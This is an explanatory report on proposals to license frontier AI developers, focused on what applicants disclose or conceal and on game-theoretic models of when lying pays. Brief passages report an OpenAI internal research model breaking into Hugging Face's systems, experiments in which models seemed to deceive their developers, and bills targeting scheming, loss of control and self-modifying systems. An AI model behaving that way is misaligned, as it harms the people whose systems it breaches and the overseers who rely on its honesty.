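# Licensing AI Developers in Advance: Disclosure, Concealment and Vetting

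## What a licence is and what the licensing authority cannot see

Under proposals to license AI developers, a company would need permission from a public authority to build or release an advanced AI system. Doctors, banks, vaccine makers and the operators of nuclear power stations already work under similar rules. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed licensing for AI to a US Senate committee in 2023, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) recount in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. A bill now in Congress would require a federal permit for work on advanced AI, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

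Whatever the details of the licensing scheme, the authority would have to base its decision on facts held by the applicant, who wants approval. The developer may tell the truth about what it intends to build, for whom, and how dangerous the system has turned out to be, or it may hide whatever would hurt its application. If the authority suspects concealment, it may start to check for itself.

The proposals mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. (A model is the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT.) Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers tend to use training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those used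 in the developer's later modifications, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* reports that draft Chinese export rules of October 2026 use the same figure alongside tests of size and performance.

The number comes from the developer's own records, and there are several defensible ways to calculate it. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the repeated stretch should count twice. They also ask whether the total should include the computing used to produce artificial training data. An authority that uses such a threshold already relies on the developer's bookkeeping to decide who has to apply.

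### Licences and their neighbours

Guha and colleagues define a licence as permission to do something the law otherwise prohibits. The authority normally reviews the case before granting one. Registration is less demanding, and Guha and colleagues liken it to ticking a box. The company tells the government who it is and what it is doing, and may then carry on. The Chinese rules contain both. A duty to register certain transfers of technology took effect at once, while the draft would require government approval before some other transfers.

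A notification duty begins when a reportable event occurs. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. An audit duty requires an outside examination, but the company can usually keep working during it. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Certification states that a person or product meets a standard, and whether it amounts to a licence depends on how the law treats those without it. An airliner cannot lawfully carry passengers unless its design has a certificate, so that certificate is effectively a licence.

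Under a liability system, developers do not need permission in advance. Anyone they harm can sue, and the facts may then come out in court. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) attributes support for licensing to a worry that some AI systems could cause damage too severe to remedy afterwards.

A scheme can be a licence without being called one. Guha and colleagues point out that pesticide "registration" in the United States works as a licence, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits and then approves or refuses. A government can also control releases without a statute that creates a licence, which is known as de facto licensing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has criticised the model evaluations that began under a White House executive order as de facto licensing, saying they may have created an "FDA for AI" through practice alone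 (the FDA, the Food and Drug Administration, approves medicines in the United States).

A power to block a release also differs from a licence, because the company may proceed unless the government finds grounds to stop it. *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, in The Business Times, describes such a power in a bill drafted by the AI company Anthropic. An unanswered question delays a company that is applying for a licence, but under a blocking power it leaves the government without grounds to stop the release.

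*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for a demanding kind of licensing, in which a firm must first run tests and the regulator then decides from the data whether the firm may go on. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) defines the term in much the same way and adds that, before approval, the firm may be barred from marketing alone or, in some cases, from development too. On Carpenter and Ezell's account, the testing and the veto support each other: the regulator bases its decision on the tests, and it can dictate how the firm runs them because the firm needs its approval.

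### What the licence covers, and when

A licence can cover a firm, a product or a project. A bank is licensed as a firm, and the authority examines its owners, managers and finances, not each loan. A vaccine is licensed as a product. Its maker submits studies to the FDA, which reviews them and sometimes inspects the factory. A nuclear power station is licensed as a project, and its operator needs permission for that specific plant and site.

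The timing of a licence can also vary. A family building a house needs a permit before construction starts, while a vaccine maker needs a licence after developing the vaccine but before selling it. Nuclear regulators require approval at both stages, first a construction permit and then an operating licence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, offer this as one pattern for AI.

In Smith's example, Microsoft, which supplied the computers for training OpenAI's models, could need a licence for its data centres. OpenAI would apply for a second licence to train a model in one of them, and a third to offer the finished model to customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the firm, perhaps any developer that spends more than a set amount a year on research, partly because some dangers are not properties of a model. For example, an employee could sabotage an internal safety system.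 Product licences are also harder to apply to AI because developers update their models often. Guha and colleagues ask how large an update must be before the developer has to apply again.

The case for licensing developers before they build a model rests on what can happen before its release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) notes that thieves may steal a model or insiders may leak it, and that developers commonly use a new model inside the company, or give it to paid testers, well before the public sees it. Use inside the developer's own company, called internal deployment, has already done damage. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's technical report gave the broadest confirmed role in the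 break-in to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. An authority that licensed only public releases would have had no reason to ask about that model.

The drawback of requiring a licence earlier, before training, is that there is no system to test yet. The authority has to judge the company's intentions from a plan, a forecast and an account of its precautions, whereas later it might have judged the system's behaviour.

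### The information gap

An applicant knows what it plans to build, which tests it ran, which results it left out of the file, and what nearly went wrong, while the authority mostly knows what the applicant has told it.

Every licensing regime has some gap of this kind, but its size varies a good deal. Carpenter and Ezell describe the conditions that keep it fairly small for medicines. A drug is an identifiable molecule, and a known firm is responsible for it. The firm must register the drug with the FDA before testing it on people, and hospitals, funding bodies and outside statisticians see parts of the trial, so the firm can hardly hide that a trial took place. Researchers know where to look for many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. A company that sold its drug without approval would have trouble getting insurers to pay for it, because they pay for listed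 products from recognised providers. Even so, the company that sponsors a late-stage trial can hold records that the regulator does not have.

Few of these aids carry over to AI. A developer can test a model with its own staff, on machines it owns or rents, without an outside institution such as a hospital observing. The points of weak fit that Carpenter and Ezell identify include the difficulty of defining the regulated product and deep uncertainty about which harms to expect. A Hoover Institution paper lists a "verification problem" among the structural obstacles to regulating AI development, as opposed to AI use. Guha and colleagues point out that only an in-depth audit could check some of a developer's claims, and that the authority may lack both the power and the staff to carry one out. Smith observes that expertise in machine learning sits mostly in companies and universities. The authority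 may therefore need the applicant's help even to understand the applicant's answers, which is one way that capture, the bending of regulation towards the industry's interests, can come about.

Much is also unknown to both the developer and the authority. Smith noted in January 2024 that even leading developers found new abilities and safety problems in their models after training and release. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the chief task of AI regulation, at least for now, is to reduce this shared ignorance. They also mention early experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers, though how far such behaviour would carry over to ordinary use is contested. A developer that reports no dangerous abilities may be lying, may be honestly mistaken, or may have deliberately not looked for them. An official with only the application would struggle to tell which.

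### Which facts an outsider can check

An authority may ask an applicant about four kinds of fact. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to check, assuming that a finished model exists and that the authority can access it.

| Fact | How an outsider can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: what the system can do | Test the system directly | Abilities that the tests did not bring out, or that later training and tools add |
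| Safeguards: what stops the system or its users from doing harm | Try to break the protections; inspect premises, logs and staff practice | Rules that staff ignore; protections that the firm later weakens |
| Ownership: who funds and controls the developer | Compare company registers, bank records and contracts | Nominees (people who hold shares or sign papers on another's behalf) and private side agreements |
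| Aims: what the developer intends to build, for whom and to what end | Infer them from spending, conduct, internal messages and informants | Intentions that nobody wrote down; plans that change |

Capabilities come first because the authority can repeat the tests instead of relying on the applicant's word. A test can show that a model is able to give working help with a biological weapon, but a test that produces no such help doesn't prove the model is unable to give it, because the testers may have asked badly. Guha and colleagues add that new prompting methods, further training or a connection to other software can raise a model's abilities after the authority has measured them.

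The order of the items in the middle of the ranking is a matter of judgement. Banks and registries outside the applicant's control hold records of ownership, so ownership might well rank above safeguards in a country with good company records. But an inspector can see safeguards working, at least on the day of the visit.

A developer's aims are almost always the hardest thing for the licensing authority to see. The same computers, engineers and model could serve a company that designs medicines or a client that wants weapons, and no test of the model would show which. The authority has to infer aims from conduct, and conduct early in a project may be consistent with either.

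If a developer needs the licence before building, capabilities drop from the top of the ranking to near the bottom, because even the applicant can only guess at them. The authority must then rely on ownership, some of the safeguards and the stated aims. A licence at this stage could prevent the most harm, but it also depends most on the facts that are hardest to check.

### Disclosure, concealment and vetting

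Honest disclosure means giving the authority true and complete information, including whatever weakens the application. Concealment means keeping relevant facts from the authority, whether by lying, omitting them, using nominees or avoiding finding them out. Avoidance is included because a developer that never runs a test has no bad result to report, and every sentence in its application can be true. Vetting means that the authority itself checks the applicant's claims, through testing, inspection, records or informants. It is stronger when the authority relies less on the applicant's word.

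A licensing regime can produce disclosure, concealment and stronger vetting in the same case. Suppose a developer applies for a licence to release a model. It hands over the full results of its biological-weapons tests, because the authority will repeat them, but doesn't mention an investor who holds shares through a friend. A year later a former employee writes to the authority about the investor, and the authority sends inspectors to vet the developer more closely.

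What a company discloses also depends on who will read it. The RAISE Act, which is not a licensing law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework on their websites. Every three months, they must also send DIGIT, the state office that will oversee them, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal deployment. A company could be more candid with DIGIT than on its website, which customers and competitors can read.

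The Act's 72-hour reporting period starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred or learns of facts that make it reasonable to believe one has, Infobae reports. The wording about reasonable belief makes deliberate ignorance less useful, though a company that reads fewer of its logs will still learn fewer facts. New York has also created ways to get information without relying on the developer. Members of the public can report suspected incidents to DIGIT, and a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems independently and help review the companies' frameworks.

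A developer may describe its aims truthfully when it applies for a licence and change them two years later, when money runs short or a new customer appears. The authority is then wrong about what the company is doing. Regular inspections might reveal the change, but they might also lead the developer to put less in writing.

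## What AI licensing proposals would make developers disclose

The current American proposals go back to May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation that September. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to register information about its models, test them before release and report harmful incidents.

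Supporters of licensing also expect it to produce safety information. Salvador's *Certified Safe* argues that approval rules do this because an unregulated firm can skip the tests or keep the results to itself. This is plausible for anything the regulator knows to ask about, but there is less reason to expect a company to volunteer a danger that the regulator hasn't thought of. The precedents are medicines and aircraft, which regulators understand better than they understand AI. Much also depends on what the law requires applicants to disclose, which varies considerably between proposals.

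### Proposals that require permission

Of the licensing proposals, ControlAI's would have the regulator ask developers the most about purpose. ControlAI is a group that campaigns against superintelligence (AI that surpasses people across most or all fields). Its undated policy paper, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes turning the US AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence.

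A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in New York's RAISE Act. It would have to submit detailed plans for managing the risks of the system's intended use, including how it would shut the system down. Large data centres would need a compute licence, and their owners would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. The threshold for data centres is 10^17 operations a second, which is low enough that a data centre just reaching it would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. The regulator could therefore learn of a big training run from the company renting out the computers, even if the developer had never applied for a licence.

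Anyone who builds an application on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare the application's purposes and intended sectors. ControlAI worries that a company might otherwise build a dangerous general-purpose model while seeking approval for one narrow use. Applications substantially similar to ones already licensed would get automatic approval, which saves work but also gives applicants a reason to describe a new product as similar to a licensed one.

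Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would instead create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, which could include code, training data and the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine the model's output). Nobody could release such a system without complying. But the system would not have to pass a test, so a company that disclosed everything about a dangerous model could apparently still release it.

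The bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" covers loss of control and scheming behaviour by an AI system, according to the summary on Congress Docket. Under the copy of the bill on Congress.wiki, the programme must also develop options for government oversight, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, based on what the programme had learned. A developer that disclosed alarming results might therefore strengthen the case for its own nationalisation.

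The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the rules for advanced AI, and work on advanced AI would have to stop until those rules existed. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and get final approval before public release. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. A developer that caught its model deceiving testers would have to choose between reporting a banned system and keeping quiet.

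The sponsors almost certainly introduced this bill on 23 September, the date Roll Call gives for its unveiling. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives 3 September, but a press release issued that day by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming". The sponsors announced the introduction in a later release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

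The sponsors' definition of superintelligence has also shifted. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The release announcing the bill's introduction covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. A company trying to match human experts would be building superintelligence under the summary's definition, but perhaps not under the release's.

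Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter would license firms as well as some of their products. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a scheme modelled on the oversight of national banks. Congress would have to approve any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority for a charter. Every charter would need approval again after ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities before release. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury. The framework doesn't yet define "AI company", so it is unclear who would have to apply.

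### Two designs that stop short of a licence

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives relies on disclosure, outside checking and a power to intervene. A large developer, meaning one that spends at least $1 billion on AI and earns more than $50 million in revenue over three years, would have to file a disclosure statement every year to develop or operate a frontier model. This is registration rather than licensing, because the official who receives the statement cannot refuse it.

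The statement would have to name the company's owners. A private company would have to list everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more, or did so in the past five years. A beneficial owner is the person who really benefits from the shares, even if a nominee holds them. A listed company would have to name only those who own half or more, perhaps because securities law already makes most holders of more than 5 per cent declare themselves.

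By the time it released a model, a developer would also have to publish a report giving the model's intended use and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers would also send the Commerce Department a confidential summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

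The bill would require developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to hire an "independent verification organisation". This verifier, rather than the developer, would hold a licence. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the official version first. The verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had flagged the weakness and the developer had failed to act on its advice.

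The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last up to 45 days. The developer could not go to court until the secretary had issued a final order, except to bring constitutional claims.

Anthropic's draft bill has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but the government would need a judge's approval before blocking a model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. In June, the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Under the bill, developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called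 the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Requiring a judge's prior approval makes the information gap more important, because officials would have to show the court evidence of danger before they could stop anything, and the developer holds most of that evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, they could act on a preliminary determination and gather the evidence afterwards for a hearing at which the secretary bears the burden of proof.

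| Proposal | Who needs permission | Before what act | What the developer must reveal | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's licences | Developers above 10^25 operations; large data centres; application makers | Training; running a data centre; building an application | Risk plans, shutdown procedures, purposes, sectors; customers (data centres) | A new independent regulator |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Developers above 10^26 operations, who must join a testing programme | Release | Code, training data, weights and other material on request | Department of Energy |
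| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers of advanced AI | Public release, with plans due before development | Development plans | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| National AI Charter | AI companies | Operating at all; releasing a high-risk system | Quarterly certificates; high-risk systems for testing | A charter authority, federal test sites, certified non-profits |
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody; large developers register | None | Owners, intended use, risk assessments, incidents | Auditors, licensed verifiers, Commerce Department |
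| Anthropic's draft | Nobody | None | Test findings | Independent evaluators; a judge before any block |

### After the November elections

None of these proposals is law. Bills from the present Congress lapse when it ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which will be much friendlier. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate.

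Democrats have now won both houses of Congress, which probably helps the Sanders–Casar bill the most. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and its sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both houses, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI development, can still veto the bill, and Democrats alone fall well short of the two-thirds of each house needed to override him.

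At the end of November, Jayapal's charter was still a framework without a bill. Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its draft among lawmakers. The FRONTIER Act seems to be the most active of the six. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. Her version would widen incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in place, whereas the original would have overridden state rules on the same subjects. A business group's roadmap for the new Congress also calls for incident reports and a power to halt dangerous releases. If this Congress does pass a federal law, it may well not require developers to hold a licence.

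### The price of a lie

The Risk Evaluation Act and the sponsors' summary of the Sanders–Casar bill include heavy penalties for breaking the rules but no separate penalty for lying to the authority. Only Jayapal's charter and the FRONTIER Act include a separate penalty for lying.

| Proposal | Penalty for lying | Penalty for acting without permission or against an order |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's licences | None stated | None stated, though a board could order a shutdown |
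| Risk Evaluation Act | None separate from non-compliance | At least $1 million a day |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None in the sponsors' summary | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| National AI Charter | Perjury, for false quarterly certificates | Civil penalties of unstated size |
| FRONTIER Act | $10,000 a day for a false disclosure statement; up to $1 million a day for a knowingly false report on a model | $10,000 a day for operating unregistered; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, with up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
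| Anthropic's draft | None in published accounts | None in published accounts |

Even if a licensing proposal doesn't mention lying, section 1001 of the federal criminal code already makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully lie to a federal agency about something material, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Perjury normally carries the same maximum. When a company files a false document, prosecutors may struggle to show which of its executives knew. Jayapal's certificates would give them a named person to start with, such as a chief executive who had signed a sworn statement. American law has required similar signatures on the accounts of listed companies since 2002. However, an executive whose staff had kept bad news from him could still sign in good faith.

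The gap between the penalties for breaking the rules and for lying matters most in the Sanders–Casar bill, under which someone who had broken the ban would risk up to 20 years for the breach and up to five for lying about it. The sponsors' summary doesn't mention lighter sentences for those who confess, and without them a guilty developer would have little reason to tell the truth. But the summary also applies the heavier penalties to attempts to "circumvent" the ban, and a court might count a false development plan as such an attempt.

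Under the FRONTIER Act, a company faces the same fine for filing a false disclosure statement as for filing none. A company that hid an owner for a full year would owe about $3.7 million, which is small for one that by definition spent at least $1 billion on AI in the previous three years. Section 1001 might still apply to whoever filed the statement.

The rule on model reports is stricter. It forbids a developer from stating something untrue and from knowingly conveying a false impression, so a misleading selection of true results could break it. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. To deal with developers that avoid testing, the bill relies mainly on a verifier, which judges whether a company's monitoring is adequate, but only the very largest developers would have one.

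### Which proposals ask about aims

Only ControlAI's licences and the FRONTIER Act would clearly require a developer to state a purpose. Under ControlAI's proposal, developers would state the intended use before training and, later, the purposes and sectors of each application. The FRONTIER Act would require the "intended utilization" of each new model at release, which is narrower than the developer's aims. A company could truthfully write "a general-purpose assistant for businesses and the public" without mentioning a planned military version, the customer paying for it or the more powerful model it hoped to build next.

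A developer that supplies a model under security restrictions could delay publishing the report, but it would have to send it to the Commerce Department by the time it supplied the model. Officials might therefore learn of a sensitive use that the public did not. The developer would owe another report only for a new model or a significant change in how it deployed an old one, so a new customer alone would not require one.

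The Sanders–Casar bill could make developers disclose more, since a plan for a system that doesn't exist yet has to describe what the company intends to build. How much more would depend on the department's rules. Jayapal's charter might do the same if it followed banking practice closely, because the founders of a national bank have to file a business plan. Her framework would also give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate, who would hear some of the company's plans directly.

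The Risk Evaluation Act and Anthropic's draft focus on the system and would reveal very little about who it is for. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would reveal more about the developer's plans, because a company would also have to disclose any work on recursive self-improvement and submit it to an audit. (Recursive self-improvement means using AI to develop the next generation of AI, with people doing little of the work.) A company would have to tell the government something about how it was building its next model. Verifiers could compare the answer with the company's research records, but they would find it much harder to check a statement of intended use.

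## When an applicant gains by telling the truth

A developer required to answer a question on a licence application can still answer falsely or too vaguely to be useful. Whether it does so depends largely on what it would lose by telling the truth. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with sellers and buyers rather than applicants and authorities. One surprising early result is that, under some conditions, the better-informed side will reveal everything it knows even though no law compels it to.

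### Unravelling

Suppose that four developers apply for licences. Each has tested its system and knows the chance that it will cause a serious accident. The chances are 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, and the authority knows these figures but not which developer has which. It grants every licence but attaches conditions, such as extra security and outside monitoring, that cost the developer $20 million for each percentage point of risk the authority believes its system poses.

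If all four developers keep quiet, the authority can only assume the average risk, 25 per cent, and each pays $500 million. The two safest would pay less if they handed over their test results: $200 million and $400 million. The authority would then know that the two silent developers are at 30 and 40 per cent. It would assume 35 per cent for both, and each would pay $700 million, so the developer at 30 per cent could save $100 million by disclosing its results too. That would leave one silent developer, and the authority would know that its risk is 40 per cent.

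Economists call this process unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with boxes of apples. If a seller who cannot lie says a box holds at least six apples, the buyer can conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the box is probably empty. The result holds even for a monopolist, so an authority with a single applicant could use the same reasoning if it had some idea of the range of possible results.

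Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion using what he called a persuasion game. One of his examples is a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. The decision-maker in his model adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that anyone who withholds information is hiding something very unfavourable, so the other side's best response is to disclose everything. A licensing authority that took this approach would treat a missing test result as the worst result the developer could have got.

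### What stops unravelling

In both models, the seller may be vague or silent but cannot lie. Grossman's examples of facts that fit this assumption include the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure after the sale. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world would not fit, because nobody could settle what "best" meant. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that the result depends on fraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. If the developer at 40 per cent can claim to be at 10 per cent without being punished, the same claim from the safest developer proves nothing.

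Grossman has a partial remedy for facts that nobody can check. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a manufacturer has built a car, but can easily tell when it breaks down, so a confident manufacturer can offer a full warranty. Buyers will then suspect any manufacturer that offers less. An AI developer could likewise promise to pay for every accident that its system caused. But the company cannot fully keep that promise if the damage exceeds its assets, and fear of damage on that scale is one of the main reasons people want licences.

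Unravelling also stops short if the authority can't tell whether an applicant knows the relevant fact. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this doubt to help explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. Suppose that half of all AI developers have never tested their systems and don't know the risk, which is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent. Developers that know their risk is 10 or 20 per cent will still disclose it. Those at 30 and 40 per cent will now keep quiet, and the authority, averaging over all the silent developers, will assume a risk of about 28 per cent.

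The riskiest developer then pays $567 million for its conditions instead of $800 million. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes such firms as riding "on the coattails" of those that do not know their risk. The untested developers pay more as a result, because the authority treats them as riskier than they are on average. Feigning ignorance gains a developer less when fewer others can plausibly claim it. If only a tenth of developers were untested, the one with a 30 per cent risk would also disclose its risk, and the authority would infer a risk of about 35 per cent from silence.

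The possibility of an inconclusive test also lets an applicant hide a bad result. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test occasionally gives no clear result. When the test shows poor quality, the seller says nothing and looks the same as a seller whose test was inconclusive. This may be a common problem with AI, where failing to find a dangerous ability is often weak evidence that the system lacks it.

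A yes-or-no licence can prevent unravelling from starting. Suppose the authority attaches no conditions and approves any system whose risk it believes to be 30 per cent or less. If none of the four developers discloses its test results, the authority assumes a risk of 25 per cent and approves them all, including the one at 40 per cent. The safest developer has no reason to disclose, because it gets the same licence either way. The authority could avoid this by refusing every application that came without test results, and the three safer developers would then disclose theirs. But the authority would refuse the developer at 40 per cent whether it disclosed or not, so that developer would have no reason to tell the truth and some reason to lie.

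Too many facts can overwhelm an authority, even if each one is verifiable. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of the seller's facts. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that any fact left out is no better than the worst one shown. If a developer had run 200 tests and officials had time to check only 20, the officials would be wise to choose the 20 themselves.

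### Why everyone gives the same answer about aims

A developer's statement of its aims is usually what economists call cheap talk, a claim that anyone can easily make and the listener cannot check. Such talk can still be useful. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine that a company, Rayco, has to give Sally either a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be bored by the easy job when her ability is high, and stressed by the demanding one when it is low, she will tell Rayco the truth about her ability. But if she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco will learn nothing by asking.

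A licence applicant resembles the Sally who wants the better-paid job. A developer that plans to design medicines wants the licence, and so does one that plans to supply a weapons programme. Both will write that they plan to design medicines. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, states the general rule: if the speaker always wants the listener to say yes, no equilibrium conveys any information. (An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which neither side can gain by departing alone.)

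Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied cases where the interests of a speaker and a listener partly conflict. They found that the speaker gives only rough information, and that talk is more informative when the two sides want similar things. Suppose that a developer's risk could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, with every figure equally likely, and that the authority sets precautions to match the risk it infers. The developer wants precautions suited to a risk 10 points lower than the true one, but not much lighter than that, because an accident would hurt the developer too.

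In the simplest version of the model, which Wolitzky sets out, the authority can get an honest answer on whether the risk is above or below 70 per cent, but not an exact figure, because the developer would understate it. If the answer is "below", the authority assumes 35 per cent, the middle of that range. If the answer is "above", it assumes 85. A developer whose risk is exactly 70 per cent would like the authority to assume 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so it doesn't mind which answer it gives. Developers with higher risks prefer to say "above", and those with lower risks prefer to say "below". If developers wanted precautions suited to a risk 25 or more points lower than the true one, the authority would learn nothing.

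Developers may therefore be fairly candid about dangers that also threaten them, such as a model that sabotages its owner's computers. They have less reason to be candid about a profitable but harmful customer, because the developer and the authority then want opposite things.

The way the authority asks can make some difference to whether a developer tells the truth. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller would praise either good if asked about it alone, but earns the same from both and so has no reason to lie about which is better. In his example, honest advice raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. A developer that was happy to release either of two models might likewise say truthfully which was safer, though probably not if it expected one of them to earn far more.

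An authority could also question the developer and its main customer separately and refuse the licence if their answers differed. In theory this can produce the truth if both dislike refusal more than anything else the authority might do, but they could agree on a story beforehand.

Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, but also to question one another's statements less. An authority might therefore hear more truth than the theory suggests and still miss many of the lies.

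### The argument that licensing leads to concealment

One argument that licensing will drive developers to hide their aims has four premises: a developer that tells the truth will not get the licence, the licence is worth a great deal, the authority will find the truth hard to check, and the expected penalty for lying is small. If all four are true, a developer that cares only about profit will lie. Each is true in some cases and false in others.

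Telling the truth leads to refusal only under some rules. Admitting that a model can deceive people would block its release under the Sanders–Casar bill, but apparently not under the Risk Evaluation Act. An authority that can attach conditions might license a model that gives some help with biological weapons if the developer agreed to filter questions and check its customers. Conditions are less useful when the developer's aims are harmful, since few would make a plan to arm a hostile government acceptable.

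A licence is worth the profit the developer would lose without it, which may be well below its income from the model. A company that failed to get a licence for its newest model could often keep selling the previous one. But a company in a close race might lose its customers and investors within months, and would value the licence at far more than a year's sales.

Some facts about an applicant are harder to check than others, and its aims are usually the hardest. But the truth is more likely to come out over time, because each new contract, employee and dispute is another chance of exposure. If that chance is 10 per cent each year, it reaches about 65 per cent over ten years. By then, however, the developer may have earned most of what the licence was worth.

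The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Most current bills set either no fine for lying or one that is small for companies of this size. But losing the licence could cost a developer far more than any fine, and individuals can go to prison under the criminal law on false statements. Even if a lie would profit the company, it may not benefit the executive who signs the application, who would receive only a small part of the profit but could serve the whole sentence.

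### When lying pays

The following sum puts the premises together. Its figures are illustrative and do not describe any real licence. Let V be the value of the licence, here $10 billion, and F the fine for lying, here $1 billion. Let q be the chance that the authority catches a lie, in which case the developer loses the licence and pays the fine. A developer that lies can expect to make

(1 − q)V − qF.

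If telling the truth means being refused a licence, an honest developer earns nothing. Lying is then more profitable as long as the expression above is greater than zero, which means q is less than V/(V + F). With these figures, the authority would have to catch more than 10/11 of liars, or about 91 per cent, to make honesty the better choice.

Now suppose that an honest developer gets a licence with conditions that reduce its value to 70 per cent of V, or $7 billion. A developer that lied successfully would gain only $3 billion more, and one that was caught would lose the $7 billion and pay the fine. Lying is then profitable only if q is less than 0.3V/(V + F), or about 27 per cent. If the authority refused honest applicants instead, it would have to raise the fine from $1 billion to almost $27 billion to get the same threshold.

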